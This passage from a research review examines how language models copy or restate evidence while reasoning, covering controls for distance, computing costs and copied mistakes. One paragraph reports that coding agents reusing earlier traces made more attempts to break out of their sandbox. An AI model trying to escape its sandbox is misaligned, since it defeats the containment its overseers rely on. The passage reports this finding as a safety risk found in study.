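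The study also tested two repairs based on this habit. One fine-tunes models to restate the question before they reason, and the other prompts them to restate it partway through. Both gave consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks under equal computing budgets, so extra computation is a less likely explanation. The change in attention accompanied the gains, but a restatement also adds new text to attend to, so the attention measurement alone cannot show that this change caused the gains.

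### Controls for distance

Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation for why copying helps:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Same traces before and after the document | Closeness to the answer | Zou and Tang |
| Traces from unrelated problems | Format and added text | Zou and Tang |
| Copy without the original document | Competition from other text | Zou and Tang |
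| Same method without the copying step | Other parts of the training | Hua and colleagues |
| Correct facts next to the question | Errors in choosing what to copy | Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues |
| Equal computing budgets | Extra computation | *Echoes as Anchors* |

Neither Attrieval nor ReContext includes a control that copies randomly chosen sentences from the same document, which would show how much of the gain depends on repeating the right evidence. DySCO includes the equivalent test for attention.

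To test the effect of distance directly, researchers could insert one correct copy of an intermediate result 2, 10 or 50 steps before the model needs it, while keeping the trace's total length the same. If accuracy fell steadily as the copy moved farther from the step that needs it, distance would be the likely cause. Measuring attention to the copy in the same runs would show whether attention fell along with accuracy.

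### Costs and copied mistakes

RecaLLM's restriction adds almost no time, because a separate processor searches the text while the model computes its next token. Copying operands does not necessarily make traces longer, either. On number comparisons, the model of Hua and colleagues averaged 1,455 tokens and 90.0% accuracy, compared with 1,461 tokens and 51.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

Methods that read the text again need more computation. Attrieval roughly doubles it. On a test of claims about books, ReContext took 62 minutes, compared with 44 for the unmodified model and 133 for DySCO. With five traces, Trace as State takes six runs to produce one answer. It also prevents the system from reusing its stored keys and values for the document, since these depend on all the preceding text.

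Reusing traces may also pose a safety risk. In later work, Zou and Tang saw coding agents make more attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, when they reused traces than when they used ordinary reasoning. They suspect that repeating the traces adds emphasis to risky ideas in them.

An exact copy can also preserve a mistake. If the AIME model had already written −468sinθ as its total, RecaLLM's rule would have let it quote that total. The training reward compared quotations with evidence in the prompt, so it did not teach the model to tell a correct result in its own trace from a wrong one.

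A wrong copy near the answer can outweigh correct evidence further away, as Li, Shi and Li found with outdated conclusions. In their prompt for the link tasks, Zou and Tang warn the model that the old traces may contain mistakes and tell it to check them against the list. The model can do this only because their method keeps the original text.
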